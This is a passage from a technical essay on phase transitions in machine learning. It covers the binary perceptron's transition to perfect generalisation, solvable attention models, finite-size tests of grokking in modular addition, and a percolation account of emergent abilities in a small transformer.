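Two quantities compete. A student close to the teacher makes fewer errors, but there are far more students at a distance. The number of students with overlap $R$ is roughly $e^{Ns(R)}$, where

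$$s(R) = -\frac{1+R}{2}\ln\frac{1+R}{2} - \frac{1-R}{2}\ln\frac{1-R}{2}$$

is the entropy per weight. With 1,000 weights, about $10^{182}$ students agree with the teacher on exactly 850 of them, which makes $R = 0.7$. Each example eliminates about a quarter of these students. After 1,000 examples, on average about $10^{55}$ of them still fit all the data. After 1,500 examples the average is $10^{-8}$, so almost certainly none is left.

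The average number of surviving students at any overlap is roughly

$$\exp\Big\{N\big[s(R) + \alpha\ln(1-\varepsilon(R))\big]\Big\}.$$

Once $\alpha$ exceeds about 1.448, the exponent is negative for every $R$ between 0 and 1. Lyuu and Rivin, in *Tight Bounds on Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons*, proved that the expected number of wrong students that fit the data goes to zero above this ratio and grows exponentially below it. Eric Baum and Lyuu had already proved, in *The Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons*, that the teacher is almost certainly the only perceptron that fits the data at $\alpha = 2.0821$.

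The real transition happens with even fewer examples than the average suggests. At $\alpha = 1.35$, nearly all training sets eliminate every wrong student, but a few leave so many that the average number of survivors is still enormous. Physicists describe a typical training set by averaging the logarithm of the number of survivors instead. They do this with the replica method, a calculation with several copies of the student that is not mathematically rigorous. Géza Györgyi used it in 1990 to predict a first-order transition to perfect generalisation. Barbier and colleagues later proved the replica formula and evaluated it numerically, which put the critical ratio at $\alpha \approx 1.249$. They gave no formal bound on the numerical error, so the third decimal place is not proven. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) gives the ratio as about 1.245.

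The jump is easiest to see when training is very noisy. *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks* works through this case, which Seung and colleagues had solved. When $T$ and $\alpha$ are both very large, only their ratio $a = \alpha/T$ matters, and the free energy per weight, divided by $T$, is

$$f(R) = a\,\varepsilon(R) - s(R).$$

The error term is lowest at $R = 1$, and the entropy term is lowest at $R = 0$, where there are the most students. When $a$ is small, the lowest point of $f$ lies at a small overlap, and moves to larger overlaps as $a$ grows. $f$ always has a second minimum at $R = 1$. At $a \approx 1.70$ the two minima are equally deep, so the equilibrium overlap jumps from 0.58 to 1 and the error falls from 30% to zero. This is a first-order transition, like the one in the cold magnet when the field reverses. Seung and colleagues report in *Learning Curves in Large Neural Networks*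 that the transition occurs at every temperature. Their simulations agreed closely with the approximate theory at high temperatures, but only qualitatively at low ones.

The jump depends on the weights being discrete. If a student differs from the teacher in just one of 1,000 weights, it already gets 2% of new inputs wrong, so a training set of 1,249 examples will typically contain about 25 that rule it out. With discrete weights, the student can't improve through ever smaller corrections. Barbier and colleagues also found no transition in a perceptron in which some weights are zero and the others follow a bell curve, where the error fell smoothly as data increased. Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung likewise found in *Learning from examples in large neural networks* that if the training error is a smooth function of continuous weights, the error on new inputs eventually falls in inverse proportion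 to the number of examples.

### Why an algorithm can miss the better state

Above $\alpha = 1.249$, the examples almost certainly identify the teacher, and one could find it by checking every possible student. With 1,000 weights, there are about $10^{301}$ students to check. Practical algorithms instead improve an estimate step by step and can get stuck.

Barbier and colleagues studied an algorithm called generalised approximate message passing, which repeatedly updates an estimate of each weight and its uncertainty. In the infinite limit, a pair of simple equations predicts how the estimate's overlap with the teacher changes at each step. The equations come to rest at the stationary points of the free energy that determines the best possible error. The algorithm starts with almost no overlap and stops at the first stable resting point it reaches. For $\alpha$ between 1.249 and about 1.493,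 this is still the poor state. The better state is the equilibrium one, but the algorithm can't cross the barrier to reach it, just as a magnet can stay magnetised the wrong way after the applied field reverses. Above 1.493, the poor resting point disappears and the algorithm finds the teacher.

Barbier and colleagues call the interval between the two ratios the hard phase. They tend to believe that no efficient algorithm can do better there, but nobody has proved it. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* lists four other algorithms that can solve the problem, at least when $\alpha$ is outside the range from about 1.0 to 1.5. Below the critical ratio, solving the problem only means finding one of the exponentially many students that fit the examples, and these still make mistakes on new inputs. Typical solutions are isolated from one another, so an algorithm can't get from one to the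 next by changing a few weights at a time.

The gap is more striking for another rule, in which the teacher outputs +1 when the size of the weighted total exceeds a threshold, whatever its sign. If the threshold makes the two outputs equally common, Barbier and colleagues calculate that the best possible student goes straight from random guessing to perfect generalisation at $\alpha = 1$. No student could generalise perfectly with fewer examples, because the teacher has $N$ binary weights and each label supplies at most one bit. Message passing needs $\alpha \approx 1.566$. An ordinary neural network with two hidden layers (layers of units between input and output) learned the rule only approximately, even with far more examples.

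The perceptron therefore has two sharp thresholds. The equilibrium transition happens at 1.249, but an experimenter using message passing on very large systems would see the error jump at 1.493 and might easily mistake that for the equilibrium transition.

### A solvable model of attention

The perceptron transition separates poor learning from perfect learning. *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model* (Cui, Behrens and colleagues, 2024) derives a transition between two ways of doing the same task. The network is a single attention layer, which replaces each token (a word or piece of a word) with a weighted mixture of all the tokens in the sequence. The mixing weights, which make up the attention matrix, can depend on where the tokens are (positional) or on what they are (semantic).

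In the version that they analyse most closely, every "sentence" has two tokens, each of them a list of $d$ random numbers. A teacher mixes the two tokens using the attention matrix

$$(1-\omega)\,\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\tfrac{1}{d}\,xQ_\star Q_\star^{\top}x^{\top}\right) + \omega A .$$

Here $x$ contains the tokens, $Q_\star$ is a hidden list of $d$ weights, and softmax turns scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The first term is semantic, and the second is positional because $A$ is the same for every sentence. In the main example, $A$ takes 60% of each output from the token in the same position and 40% from the other token. The number $\omega$ sets the balance between the two terms, from purely semantic at 0 to purely positional at 1.

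The student has its own list of weights, $\hat Q$. A fixed signal added to each token marks its position, with $p_1$ for the first token and $p_2 = -p_1$ for the second. The order parameters $m$ and $\theta$ describe what the student has learned, where $m$ is the overlap of $\hat Q$ with $p_1$ and $\theta$ is the overlap of $\hat Q$ with the teacher's $Q_\star$. Cui and colleagues let $d$ and the number of training sentences $n$ go to infinity with $\alpha = n/d$ fixed, while each sentence stays two tokens long.

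In this limit, they found two minima of the training loss. At the positional solution, $m$ is positive and $\theta$ is zero. At the semantic solution, $m$ is zero and $\theta$ is positive. The positional solution has the lower loss when there is little data, but the semantic solution has the lower loss above a critical ratio $\alpha_c$, so both order parameters jump there. The value of $\alpha_c$ depends on $\omega$ and generally rises as the task becomes more positional, because the semantic part is then harder to detect.

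The semantic solution also affects performance. Cui and colleagues compared the student with a simpler linear model that can use only positions. In their main example, the linear model did better on new sentences while the student used the positional solution. In every setting they tried, the student outperformed the linear model only at or above $\alpha_c$.

The simulations support the calculated positions and depths of the two minima. With $d = 1{,}000$, networks trained by gradient descent, the standard training method, ended close to the predicted values of $m$ and $\theta$. In another set of runs at $\alpha = 1.5$, with $d$ between 10 and 500, the values varied less from run to run as $d$ grew. But Cui and colleagues started training close to the minimum they wanted to reach, and for the semantic solution they started at the teacher's weights. From random starting weights, training could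 end in either minimum or get stuck somewhere else. The simulations therefore don't show that ordinary training would switch solutions at $\alpha_c$.

The derivation also assumes that a message-passing algorithm converges. Cui and colleagues found no minimum lower than the one they treat as the global minimum, but they did not prove that none exists.

They did find the same two kinds of solution in a more realistic small transformer, trained to count how often each token occurs in a 15-token sequence. They first trained it with either its positional or its semantic information removed, then put the missing parts back and continued training. Both solutions persisted and counted with almost 100% accuracy. This makes it more plausible that real transformers have competing solutions, but it does not show a transition between them.

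### Deeper networks

*Statistical physics of deep learning* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) extends the teacher-student approach to networks with several layers. The width of each layer grows in proportion to the number of inputs $d$, so the number of weights grows as $d^2$, and the number of examples $n$ must too. The control parameter is therefore $n/d^2$ instead of $n/d$.

In a network with one hidden layer, Barbier and colleagues found two phases. With little data, the student learns the best quadratic approximation to the teacher's output, but none of its units corresponds to a unit in the teacher. Above a critical amount of data, the student's units begin to align with particular units in the teacher, which the researchers call specialisation. If the teacher's units contribute equally to its output, the student's units all specialise together. If their contributions differ,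 the student learns the strongest units first and the weaker ones in a series of separate transitions as data increase. In deeper networks, the layers nearest the input need the least data to specialise. The theory gives the order of these changes as the amount of data increases, but not their order during training.

They also argue that, for many teachers, the time needed to reach specialisation grows exponentially with $d$. In their experiments on networks with one or two hidden layers, the algorithms tended to get stuck before specialising when the teacher's output weights were discrete.

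*Bayes optimal learning of attention-indexed models* (2025) derives phase transitions for attention layers with much larger weight matrices than those Cui and colleagues studied. What the network can learn changes with the amount of data, the length of the sequences and the width of the attention layer. In this setting, a message-passing algorithm matches the best possible performance, so a gap between the two is not inevitable.

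### Copying and in-context learning

In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a pattern from its input without any change to its parameters. One mechanism behind it is the induction head, which continues a sequence such as "A B … A" with "B". To do this, an earlier layer has to copy information from each token to the next. Lavie and colleagues derived how a single attention layer learns this copying step as the number of training sequences $P$ increases.

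Their order parameters measure how much the attention matrix spreads evenly over all tokens and how much it concentrates on the previous token. The ensemble is a Bayesian posterior over attention matrices. They let the network width go to infinity first, and then the sequence length $L$.

The result depends on the type of attention. With softmax attention, which standard transformers use, the layer goes directly from even attention to copying in a first-order transition. In the main example, this happens at about 300 sequences. The critical number of sequences, $P$, grows roughly as $L\ln^2 L$.

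Linear attention, a simplified form without softmax, first has a continuous transition from ignoring the context to attending evenly to all of it. In the main example, this occurs at about 23 sequences according to the formula, but nearer 100 according to the discussion of the experiments. Copying then develops gradually, which Lavie and colleagues classify as a crossover. They argue that no further singularity can occur because the first transition has already broken the symmetry. That argument is incomplete because a first-order transition does not need to break a symmetry, and the jump with softmax attention doesn't. The gradual change in the calculated order parameters is better evidence for a crossover.

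Networks trained in the usual way followed the predictions closely. With softmax attention, every run reached the global minimum, so the network did not get trapped as the perceptron algorithms do. With linear attention, some runs could end in other minima, and the reported results include only runs that reached the global one.

Lavie and colleagues' formula uses the sequence length and the number of different tokens to predict a first-order transition in copying, and it matched their experiments. Their conclusion that such a transition makes copying intrinsically unpredictable from observable quantities is therefore true at most for someone who watches only the network's behaviour. They study only the copying step, with the correct outputs supplied in training, so they have not derived a phase transition in in-context learning as a whole.

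### How far the derivations apply

These results establish that learning can have genuine phase transitions. The evidence for the binary perceptron includes a rigorous proof of the formula behind the transition. The derivations for attention and for deeper networks rely on approximations or unproven assumptions, but simulations support them.

This precision depends on simplified data. Most of the models use random inputs with no structure, so the teacher's rule is the only thing to learn. In text, by contrast, words depend on one another over long distances. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues tested their theory on more realistic inputs, images of handwritten digits, but a teacher network still generated the labels.

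The order parameter, which is the student's overlap with the teacher's weights, also depends on having a teacher. A language model trained on text has no known set of correct weights, so researchers can't calculate this overlap. They would have to find another quantity that distinguishes the phases, and a benchmark score may not be suitable.

The learner is often idealised too. A Bayes-optimal student is given the teacher's architecture and the distribution its weights were drawn from, and it makes the best possible use of the data. Its critical ratio therefore limits what any learner can do with those data. Ordinary training may need more data or settle in a different state.

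A phase transition in a solved model does not imply one in a similar network. The perceptron's transition disappears when its weights follow a continuous distribution, and replacing softmax with linear attention makes a sudden switch to copying gradual. Language models have continuous weights, usually softmax attention, and many features that the solved models leave out, any of which could affect whether a transition occurs.

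The control parameter may also differ from what developers change. In the solved models, the transition happens when the ratio of training data to parameters changes. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues argue that their limit is relevant to large language models because the most efficient use of computing power increases parameters and data in equal proportion. But that keeps the ratio constant, so a family of language models built this way would never cross the transition just by getting bigger.

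## Is grokking a phase transition?

In grokking, a network generalises long after it has fitted its training examples. Test accuracy stays low for most of training and then rises steeply, so people often describe grokking as a phase transition. A steep rise alone does not establish a phase transition, but researchers have also derived one in a simplified network and run finite-size tests on small transformers. Both give the phase-transition view some support, but neither explains why generalisation is delayed.

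### Delayed generalisation in modular addition

Alethea Power and colleagues reported the effect in *Grokking: Generalization Beyond Overfitting on Small Algorithmic Datasets* (2022). They trained small transformers on arithmetic tables with some of the entries missing. In modular addition, for example, the answer to $a + b$ is the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number $p$. If $p$ is 97, then 50 + 60 gives 13, and the full table has 97² = 9,409 entries. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so it has to learn the arithmetic from the entries in its training data.

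The networks soon answered nearly all the training questions correctly but did badly on the missing entries, as one would expect if they had memorised the answers. Power and colleagues kept training them, and much later accuracy on the missing entries rose to almost 100%. The less of the table they used for training, the longer this took.

Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a one-layer transformer does modular addition after grokking, in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). The network places the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock. It picks a frequency $w = 2\pi k/p$, where $k$ is a whole number, and represents $a$ by $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$. It does the same for $b$. Multiplying these values gives the position of the sum, because

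$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb),$$

and a similar formula gives the sine. The network then scores every possible answer $c$ by $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, added up over a handful of frequencies.

The right answer gets the highest score. If $c$ is the remainder when $a+b$ is divided by $p$, then $a+b-c$ is a multiple of $p$ and every cosine equals 1. For a wrong answer, every cosine is below 1. One frequency would be enough in principle, but the margin would be tiny, since with $p = 97$ two wrong answers score 0.998. Extra frequencies help because a wrong answer that scores close to 1 at one frequency usually scores much lower at another. With $p = 11$ and $k = 1, 2, 3$, the right answer scores 3 and the best wrong one 1.11. If the network used every $k$ from 1 to $p-1$, the right answer would score $p-1$ and all the others −1.

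Once Nanda and colleagues knew the frequencies, they could track this mechanism during training with what they called progress measures, without relying on test accuracy. One measure was the loss after they removed everything except the key frequencies from the network's output. Another was how much worse the network did on its training examples after they removed only the key frequencies. Both showed the mechanism growing gradually, starting well before test accuracy rose.

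In their account, the network first memorises the training examples, then builds the wave mechanism alongside the memorised answers. Weight decay, which constantly shrinks the weights during training, then removes the memorised answers, and test accuracy jumps during this last stage. The jump is therefore a poor guide to when the network learned to add. But gradual change during training does not rule out an equilibrium phase transition.

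### A first-order transition in a two-layer network

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, derived such a transition. Their main example uses a teacher and a student. The input $x$ is a list of $d$ random numbers, and the teacher combines them using a list of weights $w_*$ of length 1. Its output is

$$y = w_*\!\cdot x + \varepsilon\left[(w_*\!\cdot x)^3 - 3\,w_*\!\cdot x\right].$$

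The first term is a straight line, and the bracket adds a cubic curve whose size depends on $\varepsilon$. The student has $N$ hidden units. Each unit computes its own weighted sum of the inputs and applies an S-shaped function to it, and the student's output is a weighted sum of the results. The student learns the straight line much more easily than the cubic curve.

Rubin and colleagues trained student networks with weight decay and random noise until they reached equilibrium. The order parameter is the overlap $\Phi = w \cdot w_*$ between one hidden unit's weights $w$ and the teacher's weights $w_*$. Each network therefore has $N$ overlaps, one for each hidden unit, whereas in the perceptron a single overlap described the whole student. The theory gives the distribution of these $N$ overlaps.

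In the limit of large networks, that distribution depends on a single combination of settings, which they call the effective interaction:

$$u = \frac{n^2\sigma_a^2}{\sigma^4 d N}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples, $\sigma^2$ is the strength of the noise, and $\sigma_a^2$ controls how large the output weights tend to be. The probability of an overlap $\Phi$ is proportional to $e^{-d\,S(\Phi)}$, with

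$$S(\Phi) = \frac{\Phi^2}{2\sigma_w^2} - \frac{2u}{\pi}\,\frac{\Phi^2}{D}\left(b - \frac{2c\,\Phi^2}{D}\right)^2, \qquad D = 1 + 2\sigma_w^2 + 2\Phi^2.$$

$S$ plays the same role as the function $\varphi$ in the magnet, and $d$ replaces the number of spins. The first term comes from weight decay, which favours an overlap of zero ($\sigma_w^2$ is the typical size of the input weights without data). The second term favours units that help reduce the error, where $b$ and $c$ are the amounts of the linear and cubic parts that the student still gets wrong. When $\varepsilon$ is negative, the two parts of the bracket reinforce each other as $\Phi$ grows. A unit that is already well aligned with the teacher then gains more from aligning further, so a separate minimum can form far from zero.

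For $\varepsilon = -0.3$, the critical value of $u$ is about 30.2. The theory has three phases:

- Below the critical value, $S$ has its lowest point at $\Phi = 0$, and the overlaps of all the units fluctuate around zero. The student learns little of the cubic part.
- At the critical value, two more minima become equally deep, at overlaps close to 1 and −1. Some units move there, and the rest stay around zero. This mixture persists over a range of $u$.
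- Once $u$ is high enough, only the minima away from zero matter, and all the units align with the teacher.

Rubin and colleagues compare the middle phase to droplets in a vapour. Compressing vapour in a closed container raises the pressure until droplets form. If all the vapour condensed, the pressure would fall so much that the droplets would evaporate again, so liquid and vapour coexist. In the network, the remaining error corresponds to the pressure. Each unit that aligns with the teacher reduces the error, which makes aligning less advantageous for the other units.

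This makes the transition less dramatic for the whole network than "first-order" suggests. A single unit has to jump from one minimum to another, but the fraction of units that have jumped can grow continuously from zero. The average output therefore abruptly starts to change at the threshold, but it doesn't jump to a new value.

Suppose a network has $u = 10$. Since $u$ grows with the square of the number of examples, reaching 30.2 takes $\sqrt{30.2/10} \approx 1.74$ times as much data if nothing else changes (for example, 1,740 examples instead of 1,000). Dividing the noise $\sigma^2$ by 1.74 or making the network about a third as wide would have the same effect on $u$.

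To test the theory, Rubin and colleagues trained 200 networks for each setting, lowering the noise to drive the transition. Their standard network had 700 hidden units, 150 inputs and 3,000 examples, and they also scaled these numbers up and down together. For the standard network, the formula gives $u \approx 30.2$ at $\sigma^2 = 0.18$, and the trained networks began to learn the cubic part at around that noise level. The change was sharper in larger networks. The agreement was good below the threshold and worse near it, as expected in finite systems. However, the noise levels were 0.05 apart, which is too far to locate the threshold precisely.

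They also applied the theory to modular addition, using a network that squares each hidden unit's total input. The target is the sum of waves described above, which covers all frequencies. The calculation again gives a mixed phase, and the weights of the aligned units form cosine waves, as in networks that Andrey Gromov had trained earlier. Over the mixed phase, the error in the average output falls by about 30%. To make the calculation manageable, they added an unusual form of weight decay, though they report similar results for a more natural one.

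This is hard to treat as a theory of grokking for two reasons. It describes equilibrium, so it does not predict how long training takes. Its main approximation also replaces sums over the training examples with averages over all possible inputs, which removes the difference between training and test performance. Without that difference, there can be no delay between fitting the training examples and generalising. In the modular-addition version, the training set is the entire addition table, so no entries are left to test the network on.

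Rubin and colleagues acknowledged this and tried to address it with an experiment. They trained 50 networks at each of three widths on only 600 examples, with a stronger cubic term. As they reduced the width from 2,800 units to 700, two new minima appeared in the distribution of overlaps. In the narrowest networks, the test loss also dropped sharply after a long delay. So the transition and the delay can occur together, but the link between them remains a conjecture.

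### A finite-size test on transformers

Bi and colleagues had no solvable model, so they applied physicists' tests for a phase transition to trained transformers. All their networks had the same design, with two layers and activations 128 numbers wide. The control parameter was the fraction $f$ of the addition table used for training, and the system size was $p$. Increasing $p$ enlarges the task without changing the network. They used only prime values of $p$ because other values would add structure to the arithmetic.

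Their order parameter, the spectral head–tail contrast, measures how concentrated the network's activations are. They ran each trained network on examples held out from training and recorded the activations just before the output. The activations vary in up to 128 independent directions, which one can rank by variance. The contrast is

$$m = \ln\frac{\text{variance in the five largest directions}}{\text{variance in all the others}}.$$

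If the top five directions hold half the variance, $m$ is 0, and if they hold 90%, $m$ is about 2.2. A network that adds using a few waves should have a high $m$, because each wave needs only two directions. Bi and colleagues averaged $m$ over the last 40 measurements in each run, so their results describe networks at the end of training rather than the jump during it.

They ran a coarse sweep over many sizes and then a denser one near the apparent transition.

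| | Coarse sweep | Dense sweep |
|---|---|---|
| Primes $p$ | 13, from 53 to 251 | 6, from 149 to 397 |
| Training fractions $f$ | 10, from 0.15 to 0.80 | 11, from 0.36 to 0.46 |
| Seeds per setting | 50 | 50 |
| Fraction at which the Binder curves cross | 0.390 | 0.418 |
| Spread of the crossings | 0.057 | 0.019 |
| AIC difference in favour of a power law | 11.4 | 16.8 |
| Lowest Binder value, extrapolated to infinite $p$ | 0.001 ± 0.157 | −0.67 ± 0.11 |

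The contrast rose with the amount of training data, more steeply for larger primes. The Binder curves for different primes crossed at nearly the same fraction of training data, and the crossings did not drift significantly with the size of the prime, as one would expect at a transition. But Bi and colleagues kept only the crossings on the main branch and discarded outliers, and an earlier analysis of the coarse sweep had put the crossing at 0.411.

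To test for a crossover, they fitted two curves to the peak susceptibilities, using one peak per prime. One curve was a power law, which keeps growing, and the other levels off. They compared the fits using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a score that penalises poor fit and extra adjustable numbers. Each curve had two adjustable numbers, so the difference in AIC depended only on fit. A difference of 11.4 means that the levelling curve's squared error was about 2.4 times as large as the power law's. In the dense sweep, it was about 16 times as large.

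Subtraction and multiplication, which they tested only on the coarse grid, gave crossings at 0.465 and 0.431 and AIC differences of 9.2 and 8.7.

Bi and colleagues' tests did not settle whether the transition is first-order or continuous. They found negative Binder values for their two largest primes, which points towards a first-order transition, but the distributions over seeds had only one peak. A long tail of unusual networks could also make the Binder value negative, so Bi and colleagues were right to leave the question open.

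### How strong is the finite-size evidence?

The comparison of curves is weaker evidence than the AIC differences suggest, because the power law was compared with only one other curve. That curve, a constant times $1 - e^{-bp}$, always grows in proportion to $p$ at first and then flattens, but many crossovers behave differently. For the magnet in a weak field, for example, the same comparison would wrongly favour a power law if measurements stopped at 3,000 spins. Bi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one simple alternative and not every possible crossover.

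Bi and colleagues also depart from the physicists' definition of susceptibility by multiplying the variance by the number of seeds, which is always 50, instead of by the size of the system. A growing peak therefore means that the variance itself grows with $p$, whereas in a magnet at its transition the variance shrinks as the magnet grows. The contrast has no upper limit, and larger primes may widen its range of possible values. In that case the peak could grow even if the change stayed smooth.

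The fluctuations are differences between networks trained with different random seeds, because a trained network doesn't keep moving among its possible states as a warm magnet does. All 50 networks at a given setting had the same training examples but differed in their starting weights and other random choices during training, so their variance measures how much the outcome depends on those choices. In a magnet, the variance also measures how strongly the system responds to a small change in the applied magnetic field, but nobody has established a similar link for these networks.

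The Binder cumulant has a related problem, because it depends on where the order parameter's zero lies. In a magnet, the symmetry between up and down sets the zero, but the head–tail contrast is zero when the top five directions hold exactly half the variance, so its zero depends on the choice of five. Bi and colleagues treat the contrast as always positive, but the formula also allows negative values. A bell curve centred on zero gives a cumulant of 0, and the same curve shifted by two standard deviations gives 0.43. Moving the zero could also move the crossings. Using three directions instead of five led to the same verdict, but using ten made the result less clear.

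The sizes also span only a factor of 7.5, from 53 to 397, and finite-size effects can easily mislead over such a short range. Bi and colleagues tried to measure critical exponents but failed. Their estimates of $1/\nu$, for example, ranged from 0.5 to 3.0 depending on which pair of primes they compared. Without stable exponents, they couldn't check whether the transition belongs to a known universality class.

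It is also unclear what the infinite limit would be. The network stays 128 numbers wide as the task grows, so it may eventually become too small. Bi and colleagues expect this could change the behaviour at much larger $p$. A family of networks that eventually fails at its task has no obvious thermodynamic limit, and widening the network with $p$ would create a different family.

Training time is a further complication, perhaps the most important one. Each run lasted at most 40,000 steps, so a network that would have generalised at step 60,000 counts as one that didn't. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, Kataria (2026) trained a simpler network on modular arithmetic in 384 configurations and found that doubling the data made generalisation about four times as fast, whereas doubling the width made it only about 1.2 times as fast. With less data, some of Bi and colleagues'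 networks may have been too slow to generalise within the step limit.

The step limit also means that each example gets less training as $p$ grows. At $f = 0.4$, 40,000 steps amount to more than 13,000 passes through the training set when $p = 53$, but only about 320 when $p = 397$. This difference could affect how the change sharpens with system size.

Even so, the study improves on fitting an S-shaped curve to one training run. The curves could have stopped sharpening or the crossings could have drifted apart, and neither happened. I now think a phase transition in the final state of these networks is more likely, but I would want longer runs and a wider range of sizes before calling it established.

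### Treating training time as the control parameter

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*, also use $p$ as the size of the system, but their study is not a replication of Bi and colleagues'. In their analogy, the training epoch (one pass through the training data) corresponds to temperature, and weight decay corresponds to a magnetic field. Their order parameter is the sum of the squared weights. They trained 30 two-layer networks on half of the addition table for $p = 97$, and all of them reached 99% test accuracy between epochs 170 and 182.

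Chen and colleagues then adapted the renormalisation group to the hidden units. These have no positions in space, so the researchers arranged them in a line, with strongly coupled units close together. They merged neighbouring units into pairs and measured how the average couplings changed. From these changes they calculated five critical exponents, which differed by 1% to 10% from values measured directly on the networks.

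This agreement is less impressive than it sounds. They fitted three of the direct exponents to separate stretches of training, each covering only about a threefold range of distances from the supposed critical point, and many smooth curves look like power laws over so short a range. The susceptibility peaked at epoch 118, well before epoch 145, which they treat as the critical point. The order parameter also does not vanish on either side of that point, whereas a magnetisation would vanish on one side.

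They did find that the rise in test accuracy became relatively sharper as $p$ increased. They measured its width as the variation between runs in the time at which accuracy reached 50%, divided by the average time. Across seven values of $p$, this width shrank roughly as $p^{-0.71}$. Some narrowing would be unsurprising even without a phase transition, because the number of training examples grows as $p^2$, and large random samples of the table differ less from one another than small ones. Even if the rise became perfectly sharp in the limit of large $p$, that would describe the course of training and would not show that the equilibrium state changes.

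Wang (2026), in *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, looks instead at bursts of activity in the gradients, the quantities used to adjust each weight during training. Across eight model sizes, the way the largest bursts grow with model size changed at about the moment of generalisation. But one of the tasks has only four possible inputs, which are used for both training and testing. Wang acknowledges that this task therefore shows an abrupt improvement in learning rather than delayed generalisation.

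### Grokking as slow relaxation

A glass forms when a liquid cools too quickly for its molecules to reach a stable arrangement. They get stuck in a disordered one and then rearrange very slowly. Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, propose that grokking works similarly. On their account, training quickly lowers the loss, which corresponds to cooling, and leaves the network in a memorising state. The network then drifts slowly towards a more stable state that generalises. This would explain the delay in generalisation without a phase transition.

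To test the idea, Zhang and colleagues measured entropy, here the logarithm of the volume of parameter space with a given training loss and test accuracy. They used a one-layer transformer like that of Nanda and colleagues, with $p = 67$ and half of the table for training. Ordinary training visits only a small part of the parameter space, so they used a sampling method that records the combinations of loss and accuracy it has visited and pushes the network towards others.

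A first-order transition should have a barrier of rare states between the two phases. Zhang and colleagues found no such barrier between memorising and generalising. They also found that, at a given low training loss, networks that generalise well take up much more of the parameter space than those that ordinary training reaches first. They conclude, contrary to Rubin and colleagues, that grokking is not a first-order phase transition.

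I don't think the two results conflict that directly. In Rubin and colleagues' theory, single units cross a barrier, and in the mixed phase they can cross a few at a time. Test accuracy, which describes the whole network, might therefore improve smoothly as more units cross. Reducing a whole network to its training loss and test accuracy can also hide a barrier. Zhang and colleagues used one value of $p$ and one training fraction, so they could not test whether a transition appears as data or size varies. Their result does count against the simplest first-order account, in which the whole network sits behind a barrier and then jumps.

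"Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?" has better evidence about the delay before generalisation. Its training method, WanD, which is based on the paper's sampling technique, learned modular addition with almost no delay and without limiting the size of the weights. It often found solutions that generalised despite having large weights. This counts against theories that attribute grokking solely to shrinking weights, and it shows that the delay depends heavily on how the network is trained.

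Other explanations also attribute the delay to how training proceeds. Chen and colleagues' survey includes accounts in which a memorising solution competes with a more efficient generalising one, and others in which the network barely changes its internal features at first and learns new ones only later. Some researchers have reproduced grokking in solvable linear models. Those models have no hidden features to reorganise, so delayed generalisation alone is not evidence that a network has changed its internal organisation.

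Bi and colleagues argue that slow relaxation alone does not naturally explain why their Binder curves cross at the same fraction. This is fair, but both accounts could be right. The amount of data might determine which state is stable, while slow relaxation determines how long a network takes to reach it. Repeating their sweep with much longer training, or with a method such as WanD that removes most of the delay, could test this. If the boundary stayed near 40% of the table, it would probably reflect an equilibrium transition, but if it moved steadily towards smaller fractions, the original runs probably stopped too soon.

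## Can the structure of the data make several abilities appear together?

Grokking experiments usually follow one task, but reports on language models often describe several abilities that improve at about the same scale. This could happen because the tasks depend on the same regularity in the data, such as grammar, so a network that learns the regularity should improve at all of them. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi et al., 2024) bases a definition of emergence on this idea and tests it on a small transformer, which improved at several tasks in quick succession. The paper also proposes a phase transition to explain part of the result, but derives it for a graph that represents the training data. Nobody has yet shown that transition in the network itself.

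### A definition in three parts

Lubana and colleagues call a capability emergent, as data, computing power or parameters increase, if three conditions hold:

1. Performance improves nonlinearly on a task that needs the capability.
2. Performance improves nonlinearly on several tasks at the same time.
3. The network learns a structure in the process that generates the data, and the capability improves as the network learns this structure.

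This definition is stricter than Wei and colleagues', because a jump on a single benchmark does not qualify. The third condition also requires something like an order parameter, such as the share of a network's sentences that are grammatical.

The word "nonlinearly" is too weak, though, since almost every learning curve bends somewhere. In the version published in 2025, Lubana and colleagues replaced "nonlinear" with "discontinuous", which is too strong, because a finite set of measurements can't establish a discontinuity. Neither version specifies how the change must depend on the system's size, so a crossover could meet all three conditions. Lubana and colleagues also deliberately leave "structure" informal. Researchers who look for a structure only after they have seen a jump will probably find one, so the third condition is most informative when they name the structure in advance.

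### An artificial language

Lubana and colleagues invented a language so that they would know exactly which structures the data contained. Its grammar generates sentence patterns, such as "adjective, subject, verb, preposition, object", and a program fills them with words. Other rules restrict which words can go together, similar to how "walk" in English can describe what a man does but not what a telephone does.

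The main version has 900 entities (its nouns) and 18,000 descriptive properties, divided equally among ten classes. Any of the 90 entities in a class can have any of the class's 1,800 properties, but the training sentences pair each entity with only a random 15% of those properties, so the network never sees most of the valid pairs. Descriptive sentences give an entity a property, and relative sentences connect a subject to an object through a verb.

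They trained a two-layer transformer on three tasks. In free generation, which made up 80% of the training, the model writes a valid sentence from scratch. In unscrambling, it puts shuffled words back in order, and in conditional generation, it writes a valid sentence that contains given words. Each training step used 128 new sentences, and the results are averages over three seeds.

The network learned the rules in a clear order:

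- **About 100 iterations:** It began to write grammatical sentences. In unscrambling, the share of words in the right place started to rise.
- **About 1,000 iterations:** It went from almost never matching verbs with suitable subjects and objects to almost always doing so. Shortly afterwards, unscrambling and conditional generation improved suddenly, mainly on relative sentences.
- **About 10,000 iterations:** It started to match entities with suitable properties more often. Until then, its accuracy had stayed slightly above 10%, which is what guessing among ten classes would give. The other two tasks followed after a short delay.

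The change at 1,000 iterations is the best example of abilities appearing together. The loss on each task also dropped there, so the gains can't come only from all-or-nothing scoring, which Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues blame for many apparent jumps. The change at 10,000 iterations is less abrupt, with accuracy rising by about the same amount each time the number of iterations doubled.

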